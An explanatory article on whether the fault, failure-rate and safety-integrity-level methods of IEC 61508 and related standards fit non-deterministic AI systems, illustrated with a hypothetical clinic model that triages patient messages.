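# Risk management for non-deterministic AI systems and the assumptions of deterministic safety engineering

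## How safety engineering treats faults, failures and chance

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping engineered systems from harming people, property or the environment. It took shape in the military, nuclear and aerospace industries and later spread to railways, factories and chemical plants. In the 1980s, programmable electronics began to replace hardwired circuits in safety functions. A safety function is an action that keeps a machine or plant out of danger, such as opening a valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the main general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current second edition in 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third.

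The methods in such standards were developed for machines and for programs whose rules people wrote. A machine-learning system contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The system may respond differently to the same input, fail without any defect that an engineer can find, or change when its supplier updates it. Engineers disagree about whether the older categories fit such a system.

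### An invented clinic

The running example is hypothetical, including its figures. A clinic receives 200,000 patient messages a year, and about 2,000 of them are urgent, such as reports of chest pain or a bad reaction to a new drug. An AI system marks each message urgent or routine. Staff answer those marked urgent the same day and the rest when they can. The system marks 1% of the urgent messages as routine, which makes about 20 dangerous misses a year.

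The 20 misses are one in 100 of the urgent messages but only one in 10,000 of all messages, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a system that handles 99.99% of messages without a dangerous miss. The system also marks some routine messages as urgent. Safety engineers would call that a safe failure, since it takes up staff time but leaves nobody waiting in danger, although enough false alarms would delay the staff's response to everyone.

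### The risk-management cycle

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. At the clinic, the hazard is an urgent message in the routine queue, and the harm is any damage to the patient's health from the delay. Many misses will do no harm, because the patient telephones or goes to hospital. If one miss in 50 led to a serious injury, the clinic could expect 0.4 such injuries a year, or two every five years.

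Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that "risk" has a wider meaning outside safety engineering. ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which was written for safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

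In the cycle that Ziosi and colleagues adapt from ISO 31000, the clinic first sets the scope by writing down what the system is for, which patients and messages it will handle, and how much risk is acceptable. Its team then identifies the hazards and what could cause them. It analyses each hazard by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluates the result against the limits set at the start. Where the risk is too high, the team reduces it, perhaps by having a nurse read every message that mentions the chest, and then repeats the analysis. The team monitors risk throughout these steps and while the system is in use, since new hazards can appear and old estimates can turn out wrong.

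Engineers often evaluate risk using a grid of severity and probability. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has four categories of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a scale of probability from frequent to improbable, with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. It assigns a risk level to each pairing. A mishap that could kill counts as catastrophic, and its risk is high if it is likely to happen sometime in the life of the system, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if it is improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. A clinic that used this grid could not reduce the risk of a possible death to "low" by making it rarer, and would have to remove the hazard or limit how bad the outcome could be.

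### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which a system does not do what is required of it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes 16 seconds has failed. Because this definition depends on a requirement, it is hard to apply to the clinic, where two experienced nurses might disagree about whether a given message was urgent.

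A fault is a defect in a system that can cause it to fail. Lundteigen and Rausand instead use "fault" for the state a part is in after it has failed. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French aerospace, rail and automotive engineers, mainly uses it for the known or presumed cause of a failure. The causal meaning is more useful for software, where a defect can go unnoticed for years until some input triggers it.

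### Random and systematic failure

For AI, the most important way to classify failures is by their cause. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as reproduced in Ladkin (2018), *Systematic and random error in systems*, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation. Components differ slightly when made and wear at different speeds, so nobody can say when a given unit will break, but the failure rate across many units is steady enough to predict. If ten out of every 1,000 disk drives of some model break in a year, the clinic can plan for a 1% chance that its own drive will break next year.

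A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and the only remedy is to change the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Suppose the clinic used a program that searched messages for a list of warning phrases, and the list included "chest pain" but not "tight chest". Every message that said "tight chest" and contained no listed phrase would go to the routine queue. Restarting the program or running a second copy would not help, because the phrase would still be missing from the list.

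Ladkin warns that "random" does not have its statistical meaning in the standard: "It means that your kit breaks." He also points to a note in the definitions under which every failure of a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic one. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic by definition, even if they appear random.

Systematic failures can look like chance from outside. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a systematic failure as the result of a fault that is already present and a triggering condition that occurs with some probability *p*. Once the condition is met, failure is certain. If 300 patients a year write only that their chest is tight, the phrase-matching program fails 300 times, on days that nobody can foresee. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that one may then call the occurrence of the failures random. The failure rate can be measured,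 but it depends on what patients write as much as on the program, and it would change at a clinic with different patients. Standards also differ on which failures count as random. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* quotes a technical report, ISO/TR 12489, that includes human slips from tiredness or inattention.

The division matters in practice when engineers use spare parts as a safeguard. Bell, a British safety engineer who chaired the IEC working group on functional safety, explains that duplicating a part protects well against random faults. If each of two independent units fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million demands. But if both units share a mistake in their specification, they will fail at the same moment, and the second unit adds no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same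 reason.

### Rates for hardware, rigour for software

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least dependable, to SIL 4. Each level corresponds to a range of tolerable dangerous failures. The range is expressed as a probability of failure per demand for functions needed no more than once a year (low demand), and as a rate per hour for those needed more often or running continuously.

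| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

According to a data sheet from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, SIL 2 in low demand allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 demands. The bottom of the SIL 4 band is the lowest failure figure anyone may claim for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of Part 1 of the standard, describes this limit as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

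The hourly column applies to the clinic's system because urgent messages arrive 2,000 times a year. The system misses one in 100 of them, and 20 misses in the 8,760 hours of a year come to about 0.0023 an hour, more than 200 times the ceiling for SIL 1. In the low-demand column, one miss in 100 would just fall within SIL 1. To get under the hourly ceiling, the system would have to average more than eleven years between dangerous misses, which means missing fewer than one urgent message in about 23,000.

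For hardware, engineers can work towards such a figure from the failure rates of the parts, but for software they generally do not try. The draft from IEC states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet it allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves its target. Most of those requirements concern how people do the work. Bell, writing in the 1990s when the standard was itself a draft, describes tables that grade techniques such as coding standards and formal methods (mathematical ways of specifying and checking a program) from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each SIL. A SIL 3 label on a program is therefore evidence of how carefully its developers worked, not a measurement showing that it fails less than once in ten million hours.

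The Department of Defense's standard similarly describes the failure probability of a software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis for it. It instead uses the software's degree of control, in five categories from autonomous to no safety impact. This category and the severity together determine a "level of rigor". At the top level, developers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code and test in depth, while near the bottom safety-specific testing is enough. A programme that skips the top-level work must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

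Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defends the practice. She argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible, and that trying to do so draws attention away from the design problems behind the failures. She also applies this argument to AI, which is the disputed step.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. People who call AI non-deterministic may mean any of four things, two of which are compatible with that definition.

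One is that the system draws its outputs at random. A large language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the clinic's system works this way and gives "urgent" a probability of 0.97 for a certain message. In 100 runs on that message, it will answer "routine" about three times, although the program hasn't changed and no part has broken. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens this to "flaky tests" in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Developers can switch off the random draw by having the model always take the most probable word.

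Training also involves chance, which is easy to confuse with chance in operation. A component produced by a random training process can behave deterministically once its developers have frozen it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists random starting values for the model's internal numbers and random selection of training data as sources of chance in training. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to classical ones, but limit their analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service.

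Small numerical differences between runs are another source of variation. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the usual format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer starts with the first two numbers and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Chips that do many sums in parallel may change the order between runs. The differences are too small to affect most messages, but a message whose score is almost exactly on the line between urgent and routine could be classified either way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* classes such rounding among the unintentional causes of variation, separate from the randomness that designers add on purpose.

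A system can also be perfectly repeatable and still be unpredictable. The clinic's system might mark "my chest feels tight" as urgent and "chest feeling a bit tight today" as routine, with the same result every time. Strictly speaking, this system is deterministic, and a tester who has the message and the model can reproduce its failures at will. But nobody could have predicted them by reading the code, because the behaviour comes from data and not from written instructions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* compares models to the weather, which is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions without being indeterministic. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025) adds that nobody can fully specify the behaviour in advance or consistently check the outputs against a single expected result.

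Finally, people may mean that the behaviour changes over time, for example because the supplier installs a new version or a manager rewrites the standing instructions that go to the model with each message. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats this as a problem for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Classical safety cases depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs. The paper acknowledges that they already allow for some drift in operation, but with AI the developers may discover new capabilities after release, and the model's behaviour depends heavily on its context. Although the system may be deterministic on any given day, the clinic's 1% applies only to one version in one setting, and a wave of a new illness could make it obsolete without any update.

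A single missed message in April could result from random sampling, a rounding difference, a type of message the system consistently misses, or the March update. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes the same difficulty for developers of AI agents, who may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, random sampling, the environment, or a combination of these.

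## Does finding and measuring faults require a deterministic system?

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) describes the classical way to make a medical device safe, which is to identify the possible faults, estimate how likely each is, and prevent or control those that create an unacceptable risk. One objection is that this procedure works only for deterministic systems. A speaker from Britain's workplace-safety regulator applies the objection to HAZOP and FMECA, two long-established methods of searching a design for hazards, in slides that do not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy (HSE, 2025). According to the slides, engineers designed both methods for "conventional, deterministic systems", and neither captures risks such as a model's dependence on its training data.

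The objection starts from three reasonable premises about engineering. Engineers need a locatable cause to find a fault, a roughly constant failure rate to measure it, and a change that keeps working to repair it. The last step is the claim that a statistical system has none of these, so the procedure cannot be used on it. That step is flawed because the difficulties it attributes to randomness often have other causes.

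### Locating a cause

Suppose the clinic's system marks "tight across the chest since breakfast" as routine. If the phrase-matching program made this mistake, an engineer could read its list and see which phrase was missing. A learned component instead relies on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can inspect these numbers for errors or for gaps in what the system has learned, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

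The cause of a fault can still be found when it lies outside the code. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how well the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics fits machine learning. They accept that learned components have their own kinds of fault, which can lie in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. Other faults seem new but are ordinary software faults. For example, if an artificial neuron in a running network changes its connections at random, the fault is in the conventional software that runs the network.

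The National Academies describe a fault whose cause was found. A system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background as evidence for bears. Engineers can detect a shortcut like this by changing the backgrounds and checking whether the answers change, and they can make similar edits to the training data to remove the pattern. The clinic could do the same with messages, for example by changing the patient's age or the greeting while keeping the symptoms the same.

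It is less clear whether such failures count as systematic. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, but Petersen and colleagues note that the standard does not explicitly cover machine learning. They compare biased datasets and fragile models to ordinary bugs, because both result from an imperfect design process. Bruce Hunter argued similarly on a mailing list for safety engineers that the failures are tied deterministically to the learning process, its environment and its data. Ladkin (2019) questioned this in *Failure Modes in ML*. Learning involves trillions of calculations with rounded numbers, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

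Ladkin mainly doubts whether the cause can be traced. If the operations always run in the same order, rounding gives the same result each time, so there is a cause even if nobody can follow it. But Hunter's answer does not help an engineer much either. Suppose 40,000 training messages together pushed the score for "tight across the chest" just below the threshold for urgent. The miss has a deterministic cause, but no single message is defective, and there is nothing obvious to remove.

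If a system with random outputs has a 3% chance of wrongly labelling a message "routine" and does so, the engineer has to ask why the chance was 3% and not close to zero. Looking for the cause of that particular draw is pointless, but the engineer can look for the cause of the probability in the training data, as before.

### What counts as a fault

Salay and colleagues conclude that existing failure analysis applies to learned components. They argue that a fault in training can only raise the error rate, and that the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input, as it is for most software. This works for the clinic, where an urgent message in the routine queue is the same failure whether a phrase list or a neural network put it there. It is less helpful for a language model that writes replies to patients. "Incorrect output" would cover a wrong dose, an invented appointment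 and a rude remark, and an analyst would still have to work out which of these could happen.

Salay and colleagues argue that the assumption that machine learning breaks is complete specification. ISO 26262 expects developers to specify what each component should do and to check each stage of the design against that specification. Machine learning replaces the specification with a set of examples, which never covers every case. Some tasks may not allow a full specification. Nobody has a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, for example, but partial rules can help. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the system can discard any taller detection.

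The National Academies reach the same conclusion. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get a response between the known responses. Language can badly violate this assumption. For example, adding one word turns the urgent message "My chest is tight" into the non-urgent "My chest strap is tight."

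The clinic also has a partial specification. It can require that every message reporting chest pain goes to the urgent queue, and any exception is then a fault in the ordinary sense. But a vague message about feeling "not right since Tuesday" may have no agreed answer to compare the output with, and making the system deterministic would not provide one.

### Failure rates in deterministic and random systems

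The second premise concerns measurement. Let *x* stand for a possible input, *p(x)* for the chance that the next input is *x*, and *q(x)* for the chance that the system fails when it receives *x*. The probability of failure on the next input is then:

**P = Σ p(x) q(x)**, summed over all inputs *x*.

The values of *p(x)* make up the operational profile, the probabilities of different inputs in real use. In a deterministic system with a fixed internal state, *q(x)* is either 0 or 1, so P is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails. If the phrase-matching program's only misses are the 300 "tight chest" messages among the year's 2,000 urgent ones, P is 0.15 for an urgent message, and the randomness comes entirely from what patients write.

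In a system that draws its outputs at random, *q(x)* can also take values between 0 and 1. The sum is calculated the same way, so deterministic and random systems both have a failure rate.

Suppose one system always misses a particular 1% of urgent messages and catches the rest, while another has a 1% chance of missing any urgent message. P is 0.01 for both. If messages arrive independently, both systems miss about 20 a year, with the same variation from year to year, so a manager who saw only the annual totals could not tell them apart. Patients might notice a difference, because the deterministic system would miss the same unluckily worded message again if someone sent it a second time. As with duplicated hardware, a second run would help only against the random misses. If the clinic treated a message as urgent when either of two independent runs flagged it, the random system would miss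 one in 10,000 urgent messages.

Determinism does help in testing a single input, because one run shows whether a deterministic system fails on a given message. If a non-deterministic system fails on that message with probability *q(x)* = 0.001, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A tester would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. When engineers check a repair, the fault may therefore still be there even if the failure does not recur.

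### When the rate changes

P stays the same only if the inputs and the system's behaviour both stay the same, or if changes in them cancel out. The invented figures below divide the clinic's urgent messages into familiar complaints, which were common in the training data, and unfamiliar ones. In the second year, a new illness adds 200 unfamiliar messages.

| Urgent messages | Chance of a miss | Normal year | Year with the new illness |
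|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.005 | 9.5 misses in 1,900 | 9.5 misses in 1,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.105 | 10.5 misses in 100 | 31.5 misses in 300 |
| All | | 20 misses in 2,000 (1.0%) | 41 misses in 2,200 (1.9%) |

The expected number of misses doubles, although the system has not changed. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem with medical imaging. A trained system achieves a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A system trained at a university hospital may then be used at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

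Schäbe's 2025 paper on hardware, *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, distinguishes a probability that changes from one that ceases to exist. A heavier load on a mechanical part changes its failure probability. High voltage from a railway's power supply may destroy an unprotected unit at once, and failure rates from the laboratory then no longer apply. A similar event at the clinic might be a new web form that cuts every message off after 20 characters. Schäbe also writes that nobody knows how to describe systematic failures with probabilistic models, and that such models do not work for some of these failures. The formula does not refute him, because it assumes that the inputs have probabilities.

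For more than forty years, organisations have used likelihood and consequence to decide where to spend limited resources on safety. Johnson (2018) argues in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* that AI makes both hard to reason about when a control system has to rely on old training data in a new situation. In *Identifying the Major Safety Concerns from Machine Learning* (2018), coursework for University of Glasgow students, Johnson also asked how anyone could be sure that the training sets would be sufficient.

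The difficulty described in Johnson's paper comes from novelty, although the title refers to non-determinism. If no patient has yet written about a certain illness, the clinic doesn't know how often such messages will arrive or how the system will treat them, and the same would be true with a deterministic system. The National Academies support this concern about novelty. They find that engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind learned components before release, including the assumption that the novel cases they tested are representative of those that will turn up later. A phrase list has the same weakness when a new drug comes onto the market, but its owner can read the list and see that the drug is missing.

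### Whether a rate helps to find the fault

Khlaaf objects to using hardware methods on AI for a different reason. One such method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. She explains that it suits hardware because engineers know what each part is meant to do, how often it breaks and how long it takes to repair. FMEA does not cover failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

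Khlaaf's example from software is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. A program with this design mistake may work for months and then fail when the timing is unlucky. She considers machine learning even less suited to hardware methods, because of its non-deterministic behaviour and its growing scale and complexity.

Her claim that software safety can't feasibly be measured this way is too strong for modest targets. If nurses also read a sample of the messages, the clinic can count the misses and get a usable estimate of a miss rate near one in 100. Her claim is closer to right for the rate of one in 23,000 that the clinic would need to reach SIL 1, because the sample would have to be enormous.

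Khlaaf's claim that failure rates do not expose design problems is more convincing. In the normal year in the table, just over half of the misses come from the 5% of urgent messages that are unfamiliar. The overall rate of 1% does not show this, and the clinic would have to read the missed messages to find out. Khlaaf recommends starting with methods for finding hazards in the system as a whole, such as the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E. That advice would be equally good for a deterministic program.

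### Charging AI errors to the random-failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that functional safety requires a predictable system, and that statistical predictability is enough. A trained model is in effect a complicated curve fitted to data, so its errors have probabilities, like those of any statistical estimate. Braband and Schäbe would assign the AI's errors a share of the random dangerous failures allowed at each safety integrity level (SIL).

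Their example is a system that uses one measured number, X, to sort objects into "left" and "right". The values for left objects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m_L and spread σ_L, and those for right objects follow another with mean m_R and spread σ_R. The system answers "left" if X is no greater than a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, its probability is:

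**α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)**

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

In the clinic example, X is a score for how calm a message sounds. Urgent messages average 30 and routine ones 70, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the system marks a message urgent if it scores z or lower. With z at 49.6, α is 1 − Φ(1.96), or 0.025, so the system misses one urgent message in 40. It also wrongly marks about 2% of routine messages as urgent, or about 4,100 false alarms a year.

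In practice, the means and spreads have to be estimated from a sample and may be wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with an unfavourable bound. For the urgent messages, that means a higher mean and a larger spread, both of which make misses more likely. (The paper's text describes the bounds for the means correctly, but its formulas have the plus and minus signs the wrong way round.) If γ is the probability that a true value lies beyond its bound, the two values for urgent messages add 2γ to the risk. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, and Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the AI:

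**0.05 = α + 2γ**, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

If the clinic had estimated its figures from 100 urgent messages, the bounds would be a mean of about 32.3 and a spread of about 11.9. To keep α at 0.025, it would have to raise the threshold to about 55.6. Even if the figures for routine messages were exact, false alarms would rise to over 7%, or nearly 15,000 a year. The added false alarms would take up staff time, but a larger sample would make the estimates less uncertain and so reduce them.

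The calculation assumes bell curves. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason and say that a real project would have to justify the assumption. That becomes harder as the target gets stricter. Urgent messages arrive far too often for the clinic to use the per-demand limit, and half of its SIL 1 budget would allow one miss in about 46,000 urgent messages. The threshold would then lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 100 messages cannot show whether a bell curve is still accurate there, and patients do sometimes describe urgent symptoms casually, as in "no rush, but the left side of my face has gone numb".

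Braband and Schäbe also warn that a badly chosen model may have systematic flaws. They illustrate this with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Fitting a straight line to each dataset gives almost identical results, but when the data are plotted, only one set looks suited to a straight line. Counting such a flaw in the random-failure budget does not make it random. Braband and Schäbe end with the unsolved problem of finding checkable assumptions under which anyone could make a safety case for a program that learns to separate two classes of points on a plane. If nobody can solve it, they conclude, at least some kinds of AI cannot be used where safety depends on them.

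Engineers can measure an image classifier's error rate, but it is also much too high for critical subsystems. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They consider it essentially impossible to close this gap by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of images and the second, in IEC 61508, is a rate per hour, but the classifier would still fall short if both were in the same units.

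The National Academies also find that current learned components give too little weight to rare events. They propose dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and collecting enough training data to reach a separate accuracy target in each. The clinic could set one limit for possible strokes and another for drug reactions, so that good results on common complaints could not hide poor results on rare ones. In the formula, this means controlling *q(x)* for each kind of message as well as the overall P.

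### The dispute in aviation

Aviation engineers have argued about whether a learned component can have a failure rate at all. Pai (2023) put the question to a mailing list in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, while two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, were drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted failure modes and failure rates for machine-learning models in a draft concept paper. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither. He reported that opinion was divided in the same way as it had been over conventional software.

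EASA published the finished concept paper in March 2024 and kept the idea. Applicants should choose performance measures that give a probability for each relevant failure mode. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, the estimate should be conservative. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research. But it points out that engineers often lack precise failure rates for ordinary aircraft components too, and that existing rules require them to allow for the uncertainty.

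The agency separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and some of it remains however much data the developers collect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training data omits part of the intended conditions of use. More data can reduce it. Applicants assess how aleatory uncertainty affects the whole system, with numbers where necessary, and address epistemic uncertainty through a controlled process of data collection and training. This resembles the older practice of using failure rates for hardware and rigorous development for software.

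The standards bodies' own draft takes a different position, at least in its wording. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August 2025, describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or neither, and treats only the hardware as random. Yet the same slide equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. "Correct" must then mean that the model meets its thresholds, which it can do while still being wrong on some inputs. The standard was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development.

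Pai is right about the contradiction if "failure rate" means P, because deterministic software also has a P. There is still a reasonable case for treating conventional programs and learned components differently. Developers are supposed to correct a conventional program that fails to meet its specification, and quoting a failure rate could become an excuse for leaving known bugs in place. A learned component has no complete specification, and some errors will remain after any amount of work, so the regulator has to ask how many there are. Because this argument depends on the lack of a complete specification, it would apply equally to a model whose outputs never varied.

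### Repairs that last

If the clinic adds "tight chest" to its phrase list, the phrase will stay there until somebody deletes it. Retraining a model gives no such assurance. Salay and colleagues explain that training can produce a different model even from the same data, because it can settle on any of what may be several good solutions. Two such models may behave alike but differ greatly inside, which makes it hard to debug a model or reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. If the clinic retrained its system with 500 more messages about tight chests, the system might catch those messages but miss some about shortness of breath that it used to catch.

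The same thing could happen with a model that always gave the same output for the same message. A lasting repair is also possible when outputs are random. The clinic could add an ordinary rule that sends every message containing both "tight" and "chest" to the urgent queue, whatever the model outputs. The rule would work every time, although some of those messages would be about chest straps.

Updates to conventional software also break things, though a programmer can often see which functions a change will affect. The problem is worse for learned components because they may need frequent changes. The National Academies find that many of them operate in an open world, where new kinds of objects, vehicles or diseases keep appearing, and that engineers will have to detect these, collect data on them and retrain. Each retraining may improve the system, but the failure rate measured beforehand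 then applies to a model that is no longer in use.

Aviation has so far dealt with this by limiting changes to the model. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. EASA proposed detailed rules on AI in November 2025 that, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would keep adaptive and continuous learning out of safety-related systems. These limits keep the model the same, but the conditions it operates in can still change.

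### Which premises depend on determinism

Suppose one supplier offers the clinic a deterministic model that it replaces every Monday, and another offers a model that draws its outputs at random but does not change for a year. Testers could reproduce any failure of the first model until it was replaced, but the clinic would receive fewer than 40 urgent messages in that time, too few to estimate a low failure rate for any one version. With the second model, testers might be unable to reproduce a particular miss, but the clinic could count the misses over the year and use the result, as long as its patients kept writing about much the same things.

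A single run can therefore settle how a system treats an input only if the system is deterministic, and determinism also makes failures much easier to reproduce. A useful failure rate depends on the model and the messages it receives staying stable, while a lasting repair depends on stability from one version to the next. The cause of a failure is hard to locate in a learned component whether or not its outputs vary, because the behaviour comes from the training data as a whole. Identifying an output as wrong in the first place requires a specification. Neither supplier could give the clinic a complete definition of "urgent", so for many messages the nurses would still have to decide whether the system had failed.

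## Choosing a safety standard for a system that contains AI

A safety standard sets out the evidence that a supplier must produce before an assessor or a customer accepts a system. The evidence may show that engineers have identified and removed faults, that the system fails no more often than a set rate, or that its developers followed and documented a prescribed process. For software, the older standards rely mainly on evidence of process. Standards bodies are adapting them to AI, but several of the new documents were still drafts in late 2026.

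### AI in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508

The software part of the 2010 edition lists AI only as one technique in a table on software design. The entry, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer may still use the technique at those levels after justifying it during safety planning and getting the assessor's agreement.

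The entry also covers only AI that helps to correct faults in a running system, using rules from the system's specification. The table does not cover AI that does the system's main job, as the clinic's model would. An assessor might take the poor grade as a warning about AI in general, or might ignore it and judge the model by the requirements for ordinary software.

Some of those requirements fit a neural network badly because they assume that people wrote the program's rules. For example, the standard recommends tests that run every statement and branch of the code. In the phrase-matching program, an untested branch may contain a mistake, so measuring coverage shows the tester where to look. A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every message, so one test message may run nearly all its code. The tester would then have almost complete coverage but know very little about how the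 model handles other messages.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. It reviews each of the software techniques in IEC 61508. Most can also be used for AI, including fault trees, stress tests, version control and probabilistic testing, in which the team sets a target probability of failure and measures the actual one on a defined set of test cases. Coding standards suit the supporting software libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

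### Three classes of software technology

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI into three "software technology classes" and refers readers to TR 5469 for details. In TR 5469, Class I is AI that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further requirements and methods to address what the standards lack. For Class III, the standards are also not enough, and no known methods address what they lack.

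The IEC draft of Part 1 applies to class I alone, and to class II when combined with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III, apart from a note that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The maker of a class III system could therefore claim a SIL for the computer, but could not use the standard to support a claim about what the model does.

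The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. The wording IEC published for comment lists classes II and III directly after class I, without excluding either or attaching a condition. Someone who read only Part 3 might think it covers class III. Neither Part 1 nor TR 5469 supports that reading. TR 5469 found no methods that would reduce the risk of class III technology enough.

The classes apply to the elements of a system as well as to the whole. At the clinic, the libraries that do the arithmetic could be class I while the model that uses them is class II or III. A simple formula could also be class I if engineers chose its weights, for example ten points for "chest" and five for "tight". Under TR 5469, even a learned model can be class I if people can analyse and verify its parameters after training, but neural networks are usually too complex for that.

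The class depends on whether people can show that the software has the properties that safety requires, not on whether the software is deterministic. A deterministic neural network can therefore be in class II or III. According to TR 5469, many AI models are deterministic once trained and only seem probabilistic.

The same model can therefore fall in class II or class III, depending on which properties the team selects for the application. Suppose the clinic requires its model to catch 98% of urgent messages of the kinds it normally receives. The team can test that with known statistical methods, so the model could be class II. If the clinic instead required that no description of a stroke, in any wording, ever reach the routine queue, no amount of testing could show that the model met the requirement, and it could be class III.

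TR 5469 is also inconsistent about class III. Its classification table gives no suitable methods for this class, yet a later passage on statistical evaluation tells teams to consider the results when justifying class II and class III technology. A team with a class III model could cite that passage to support using a measured error rate as evidence, but it would have to persuade an assessor because this is not a recognised way to comply.

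### What the AI does in the system

The same model can need more or less evidence depending on its role, which TR 5469 classifies by "usage level". At level A1, AI is part of the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of the system but cannot make decisions automatically, as when it only runs diagnostic checks. Levels B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function because the designers isolated it.

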